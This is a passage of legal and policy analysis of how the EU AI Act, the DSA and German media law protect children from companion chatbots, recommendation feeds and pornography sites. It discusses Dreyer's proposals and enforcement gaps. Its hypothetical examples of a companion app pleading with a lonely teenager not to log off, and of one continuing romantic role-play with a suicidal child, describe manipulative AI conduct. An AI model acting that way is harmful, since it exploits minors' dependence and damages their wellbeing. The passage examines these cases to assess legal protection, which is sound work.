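Some companion apps could still be high-risk because they detect users' emotions. The European Commission notes that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them. As with the ban in schools, this covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. An app designed to detect sadness in a teenager's voice would therefore be high-risk, but one that detects it in typed messages would not, although the teenager may become just as attached to it.

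### What the bans could reach

Dreyer goes too far when he writes that the Act addresses no individual interaction risks. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting age-related weaknesses and could cover some companion apps. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under similar conditions. Dreyer mentions the first ban earlier in the same chapter but does not apply it to companion apps.

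If a companion character pleads with a lonely 14-year-old every time he tries to log off, and he stops sleeping and going to school, an authority could argue that the app exploits his age and has changed his behaviour. It would not have to prove intent, and recital 29 counts serious effects on psychological health as harm. An app that continues a romantic role-play with a child who talks of suicide might also meet these conditions, but an authority would have to show that the app distorted the child's behaviour rather than merely failing to help.

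Dreyer's imagined 13-year-old is a harder case because his chatbot may only be friendly, patient and always available. An authority would struggle to identify a manipulative technique, or to separate any harm the chatbot does from the loneliness that led him to it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, recommends in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the Act clearly recognise the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation. It also wants age verification, parental oversight and limits on sexualised and emotionally manipulative interactions with minors. An explicit rule would make milder cases easier to prove.

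The bans also do not require the company to have its app examined, or to document the app's effects on children, before putting it on the market. An authority would normally start investigating when children are already using the app, and perhaps only after one of them has been harmed.

### A check on children's rights before release

Dreyer therefore proposes a compulsory child rights impact assessment for every AI system that children can use. Before release, the provider would have to examine how the system affects children's rights. In the chapter for Weßel and von Gross, he compares this with the checks toys must pass for small parts and chemical limits, and with the tests companies run on medicines for side effects in children. He says the structural flaw of the AI Act is that a chatbot that simulates closeness to children can go on sale without a comprehensive risk assessment. He names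 two documents from 2025 as better models, UNICEF's guidance on AI and children and the Children & AI Design Code of the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation.

The toy comparison has two weaknesses. A toy part can be tested by checking whether it fits into a cylinder, but there is no comparable test for emotional attachment. Dreyer makes much the same point himself when he doubts that product safety methods suit fundamental rights. EU toy law also applies to products designed or intended for children's play, so it too depends on purpose. Dreyer wants to cover the far larger group of products that children can use.

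One objection is that this scope is too broad. If 91% of German teenagers use AI tools, a rule covering every system that children can use would apply to almost every consumer chatbot and many office programs. But a company could avoid a rule limited to systems intended for children by writing "adults only" in its terms. A workable rule would probably cover systems that children are likely to use in significant numbers, based on evidence of actual use as well as marketing. The Commission already takes a similar approach under Article 50, where providers must consider children if the system is reasonably likely to interact with them.

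Cost is the other objection. A large provider can pay for child psychologists and trials, but a start-up with three employees may not be able to, and might exclude minors from a useful product instead. The medicines comparison is more helpful here. EU law generally requires a company developing a new medicine to plan studies in children, even if the medicine is mainly for adults, but regulators can waive or defer the studies. Lawmakers could likewise require a short initial assessment from every provider and a full one only for systems with signs of serious risk, such as a persona that says it loves the user.

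An assessment of this kind could have helped the 13-year-old. Lonely teenagers are foreseeable users of a general chatbot, and the company could have planned for them with breaks, referrals to counselling or limits on role play. But the duty would need to include acting on the findings, and Dreyer does not say in his chapter who would review them. If only the company reviewed them, his remedy would have the same weakness he criticises in the Act, which leaves most assessments to providers.

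## Recommendation feeds and pornography sites: platform law, media law and enforcement

The feed that picks a teenager's next video on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube is an AI system under the AI Act. However, the most important rules for it are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives online platforms specific duties towards minors. Germany also has the Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag (JMStV), a treaty among its states to protect minors in broadcasting and online media. Dreyer considers feeds comparatively well covered. Neither law fits chatbots well, and a German court has cast doubt on whether the states can still enforce their treaty against companies elsewhere in the EU.

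### One feed, two laws

A feed infers what to show users next from what they watch, skip and like, but the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include recommending videos. A feed usually doesn't converse with people or generate content, so the transparency duties rarely apply either. The main rules left are the bans on manipulation and on exploiting age-related weaknesses.

In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk. The media lawyer Jörg Ukrow (2023), in *Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz und Künstliche Intelligenz*, thought this went too far even from a child protection perspective, because recommendations can also lead minors to content that helps them develop. The final Act does not include the proposal.

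The DSA covers feeds in more detail. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Dreyer tells media educators that children therefore have a right to an explanation of how recommendations work. But Article 27 requires only a general description, so a girl who wants to know why she keeps seeing diet videos probably won't find the answer in the terms.

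Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to children's rights, and to reduce them.

These DSA duties come close to what Dreyer finds missing from the AI Act. A large platform must examine the actual and foreseeable effects of its feed, regardless of the purpose stated in its documents. Classifying feeds as high-risk under the AI Act would have added a conformity assessment and more documentation, but much of the risk analysis would have duplicated the DSA. Leaving feeds off the high-risk list was therefore defensible for the largest platforms, but smaller platforms have no comparable duty to assess systemic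 risks.

"Appropriate and proportionate" is vague, so the Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in 2025. They recommend private accounts by default for minors and limits on endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks (rewards for coming back every day). The guidelines are not binding. In his chapter for Weßel and von Gross, Dreyer calls them a good first step but says they must become more binding to be more than fine-sounding recommendations.

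Dreyer also writes that the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in spring 2026, focusing on personalised recommendations and endless scrolling. He is right about the subject, but the Commission opened the proceedings in February 2024. Two years later, in February 2026, it announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA.

### Harm that builds up from harmless posts

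In a 2025 article, Dreyer and his colleague Sünje Andresen described how content that may be harmless to a teenager as a single item might do harm when an algorithm keeps selecting more of it. A teenager who lingers on a few videos that idealise submissive wives, jokes about somebody's body or discriminatory memes may be shown hundreds. Dreyer thinks the law can deal with this cumulative effect only to a limited extent. The JMStV assesses items individually, and most of them stay below its threshold for impairing a child's development. The DSA addresses the structure of a service, but each platform is responsible only for its own service. Dreyer considers the existing instruments inadequate if a girl encounters the same pattern on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

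He is right about this gap, but it is hard to close. No company knows what the girl saw elsewhere, and if platforms exchanged her viewing history, they would create a new privacy problem. A common limit on how many posts of the same kind platforms show minors in a row would reduce the total without anyone having to measure it. Under Article 45 of the DSA, the Commission can invite very large platforms that share a significant systemic risk to draw up a code of conduct, which could contain such a limit. But these codes are voluntary, and somebody would have to decide which kinds of lawful posts to limit, which is delicate when a video expresses an opinion about how families should live.

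### Chatbots between platform law and media law

The DSA's rules on minors apply to a chatbot inside a social network because they cover the AI functions a platform builds into its service. They may not apply to the same chatbot offered as a separate app, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request, while a chatbot generates its own answers and usually shows them to one person.

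Dreyer reports that the Commission believes it can bring OpenAI under the DSA only because ChatGPT also searches the web live and so works like a search engine. On this view, the DSA would not cover a chatbot without a search function.

Treating a chatbot's search function as a search engine under the DSA would give children only limited protection. Articles 27 and 28 apply to online platforms, which the DSA treats as a separate category from search engines. A search engine has to assess risks to minors under Article 34 only if the Commission has designated it as very large. ChatGPT could therefore have to assess its risks every year without having the specific duty to protect minors, and a small chatbot with web search would have neither duty.

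Some companion apps are closer to platforms. On Character.AI, users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. The DSA could plausibly cover this public gallery of characters, but probably not the private conversation in which a child becomes attached to one. Article 28 of the DSA exempts micro and small enterprises, which may include some companion app providers.

The JMStV bans some content outright and requires providers to keep other content away from children who are too young for it. The treaty does not mention AI, but Ukrow points out that its rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the content. The main question, which Dreyer leaves open, is whether a chatbot's answer counts as the provider's own content or is more like a user's post, because the user asked for it. If it is the provider's own content, the provider must put technical barriers in front of material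 unsuitable for minors. These duties are harder to apply if the answer is more like a user's post.

Treating the answer as the provider's own seems more convincing, because the user only supplies a prompt, while the provider decides how the system responds and can change this at any time. This reasoning strengthens the case under German media law but weakens the case under the DSA, because it makes the chatbot harder to classify as a platform for other people's content.

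An amendment that took effect in December 2025 allows providers to consider risks to "personal integrity" when they set an age rating. Dreyer thinks these can include excessive use and emotional dependence, so the amendment comes closer than most of the rules to addressing the problem of the 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot. But he describes considering these risks as optional, and no supervisory decisions yet show whether simulated relationships count.

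### The pornography sites and the Düsseldorf ruling

Since 2020, Germany's state media authorities have been trying to block pornography sites that do not reliably check their users' ages. The best-known cases are Pornhub and YouPorn, whose operators are based in Cyprus. On 19 November 2025, the administrative court in Düsseldorf lifted the authorities' blocking orders. Dreyer reports two grounds for the decision.

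One was full harmonisation. The court held that the DSA takes precedence over national law and rules out separate national action. Under the DSA's recitals, member states should not add requirements on matters it covers, but they may apply national laws that pursue other legitimate aims. German age checks for platforms serve much the same aim as Article 28, so it is hard to present them as pursuing a different one.

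The other ground was the country-of-origin principle in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which an online service mainly has to follow the law of the member state where it is established. Another state may act against a particular service to protect minors, but it normally has to notify the Commission and ask the home state to act first. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided in a case about an Austrian law that this exception does not cover general rules for a whole category of services. A blocking order targets a single site but enforces a general rule in the JMStV.

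The Düsseldorf court ruled in interim proceedings, which do not finally settle a dispute. If its view prevails, it will affect far more than pornography. The December 2025 amendment also introduced child protection settings in operating systems, blocks on copies of banned sites, and a way to stop payments to illegal services. Dreyer quotes the legal journalist Max Kolter, who thinks the court's view would leave these tools "largely without practical significance".

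Chatbots would be affected too. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, so it could invoke the country-of-origin principle even if ChatGPT's answers count as its own content. An American companion app with no establishment in the EU could not invoke the principle.

A report published by die medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of the state media authorities, leaves more room for national law. It finds that full harmonisation significantly limits national measures to ensure media diversity, especially in combination with the country-of-origin principle, but does not completely rule them out. This offers the JMStV only modest support, because the protection of minors is one of the DSA's own aims, while media diversity is largely separate from them.

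Dreyer concludes that if national law is blocked in this way, effective protection has to come from the EU. The Commission took a first step in May 2025, when it opened proceedings against Pornhub and three other very large pornography sites over the protection of minors, including their age checks. Smaller sites are supervised by their home country's authorities, so the protection of children in Germany may depend on how quickly authorities in Cyprus act.

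### The risks of age checks and filters

Any site that wants to keep minors out has to check adults too. Dreyer describes a paradox in which systems that protect children can create risks of their own and interfere with children's rights. An AI system can estimate age from a person's face or behaviour, but the more data it uses, the harder it is to comply with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. The DSA does not resolve this tension. Under Article 28(3), platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

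Dreyer notes that facial age estimation also raises questions about biometric categorisation under the AI Act. In 2023, Ukrow feared that a broad ban on such categorisation would hinder modern age checks and recommended an exception. The final ban is narrower and covers attempts to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, but not age. However, Annex III lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics as high-risk, and EU law protects people from age discrimination. An age check could therefore be high-risk even if the chatbot or feed behind it is not.

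Dreyer writes that AI-based filters regularly block permissible content as well as harmful content. The permissible content they block includes sex education, information for LGBTQ+ teenagers and suicide prevention services, so teenagers in vulnerable situations can lose access to information they urgently need. Mistakes matter much less on a pornography site, where wrongly admitting a 17-year-old or wrongly rejecting an adult does limited harm. It would make sense to accept stricter checks for pornography than for general information, and to require a quick way to correct mistakes.

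The media authorities themselves use an AI tool, KIVI, to search websites and social platforms for illegal content and follow links from suspicious pages. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) reproduces a draft state treaty that would give KIVI an explicit legal basis. The treaty would require a person to review every hit without delay, and the authorities to delete the personal data within 30 days if nobody confirmed the suspicion. Such a review comes before any action against a website, whereas a filter on a child's phone usually blocks a page immediately.

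### Seven authorities for one app

Dreyer lists the authorities that share responsibility for AI and the protection of minors in Germany. A companion app could concern almost all of them.

| Authority | What it supervises | A question it might ask about a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | General-purpose models under the AI Act | Does the underlying model pose a systemic risk? |
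| National market surveillance authorities | Providers of high-risk AI systems in their country | Does the app infer emotions from users' voices? |
| European Commission | Very large platforms under the DSA | Is the gallery of characters a very large platform? |
| KidD, an independent unit at the federal agency BzKJ | Child protection on smaller platforms under the DSA | Does the gallery protect minors well enough? |
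| BzKJ | Platforms under the federal Youth Protection Act | Can children easily report a problem? |
| State media authorities and their joint commission, the KJM | Content under the JMStV | Can children open sexual role plays? |
| 17 data protection commissioners | Personal data under the GDPR | Did the parents consent? |

Dreyer says that reliable coordination is missing in many places, and that even lawyers find it hard to tell who is responsible. A youth worker who reports an app to the KJM might be told there that the problem is the app's use of data, while a data protection commissioner might reply that the real problem is emotional dependence. Both answers would be correct under the law each authority applies. Dreyer fears that the burden of protection then shifts to educators and families.

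Oversight is slightly simpler for the largest companies because the Commission supervises both the very large platforms and, through its AI Office, the most capable models. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, the AI Office can also supervise a chatbot if its provider developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

### Who should supervise Article 50 in Germany

Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dates from 22 July 2026. The EU deadline for naming supervisory authorities was 2 August 2025, as the Deutscher Bundestag noted in the government's draft. That draft made the default supervisor the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

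The states objected in a joint statement (Die Länder, 2025). They argued that they are responsible for media regulation under the German constitution, and that media supervision must be independent of the government. The Federal Network Agency is subject to government instructions. The states therefore wanted their media authorities to supervise the parts of the AI Act that concern media, including the disclosure and labelling duties in Article 50 and the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups.

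The argument made by Die Länder is strongest for deepfakes in satire or art, because an agency that takes instructions from ministers should not decide whether a video mocking a minister qualifies for the lighter labelling rule. It is weaker for children. To show that their authorities already deal with the exploitation of age, they cite a rule that protects journalistic content from discrimination by intermediaries, which has little to do with a child's vulnerability. The JMStV would have been a better example.

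The states' draft treaty of 25 June 2026 is much narrower than their original demand. It would make the media authorities responsible only when media service providers offer or use AI systems for journalistic or advertising purposes. The authorities would supervise a newspaper's chatbot, but not the general chatbot in Dreyer's example. According to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the heads of government plan to sign the treaty by January 2027, and it would take effect on 1 August 2027. In August 2026, the Senat von Berlin (2026) still thought the text might need adjusting to the new federal law.

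The federal law also raised a wider concern about fragmentation. In March 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, complained that the draft encouraged duplicate structures at federal and state level, as recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). An amendment documented by the Bundesrat (2026) provides for a joint federal and state committee on AI, which should help the authorities that enforce the AI Act to apply it consistently. The committee will be less help to the youth worker who needs to find out whether the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR or the JMStV applies.

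### Naming AI in German media law

Dreyer wants the JMStV to name AI systems explicitly, especially chatbots and companion apps that children can use. He takes the idea from Ukrow, who suggested mentioning AI systems in the section on the treaty's scope. Dreyer expects this to clarify that AI companies are responsible for protecting minors, and to bring them into Germany's system of supervised self-regulation. Both men propose a larger role for institutions they have worked for. Dreyer holds posts in the self-regulation bodies, and Ukrow wrote his report for the KJM and also wanted it to become a supervisor under the AI Act. The proposal still addresses a real uncertainty about who is responsible for a chatbot's answers.

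But the proposal could lead to the same kind of conflict with EU law as the pornography case. Recital 9 of the AI Act leaves national laws on the protection of minors unaffected "insofar as they are not specific to AI systems" and pursue other legitimate aims. The JMStV is not specific to AI today because it never mentions AI. If the states added a clause on chatbots, a company could argue that the recital does not cover that clause.

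Dreyer himself wrote in his 2025 report that the Act's full harmonisation largely precludes separate German rules on AI, and he does not explain in his 2026 chapter how his proposal fits with this. Ukrow, writing before the text was final, was more optimistic. He thought the Act would not automatically prevent new national rules to protect minors, but foresaw that the EU might one day treat it as exhaustive and try to stop the states from making them.

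The states could reduce the risk by writing that a service is responsible for the content it generates, whatever technology it uses. This would cover chatbots without singling out AI. Ukrow also suggests a mandatory youth protection officer for anyone who puts an AI system on the German market, which would be much harder to defend. So would a recommendation by die medienanstalten to state more clearly that chatbots must identify themselves, because Article 50 already regulates this. Even a well-worded clause would not overcome the country-of-origin principle, so it would mainly help against companies in Germany or outside the EU.

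The states have an opportunity to consider this in their media reform, which they split into two parts. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the first part mainly implements EU law. The second is to change the substance of media law, including the JMStV. Dreyer and four co-authors have commented on the proposal for the second part in an expert opinion published by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research.

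### The Digital Fairness Act

Dreyer also thinks the Digital Fairness Act could bring structural progress if it treats the protection of minors as a matter of design for all digital services and sets binding limits on manipulative and AI-based practices aimed at them. The Act, an EU consumer protection law, was still in preparation when he wrote his chapter in 2026.

An EU-wide rule against designs that pressure children to stay online would avoid several of the problems above. It could apply to both feeds and companion apps, and no one would have to decide whose content they carry. National authorities would be enforcing EU law, so companies could not object that a member state had acted alone. But the rule would still need an authority able to enforce it quickly across borders, and children would have to wait for the rule to take effect. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal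 to entry into force, and Dreyer does not expect any of his reforms soon.
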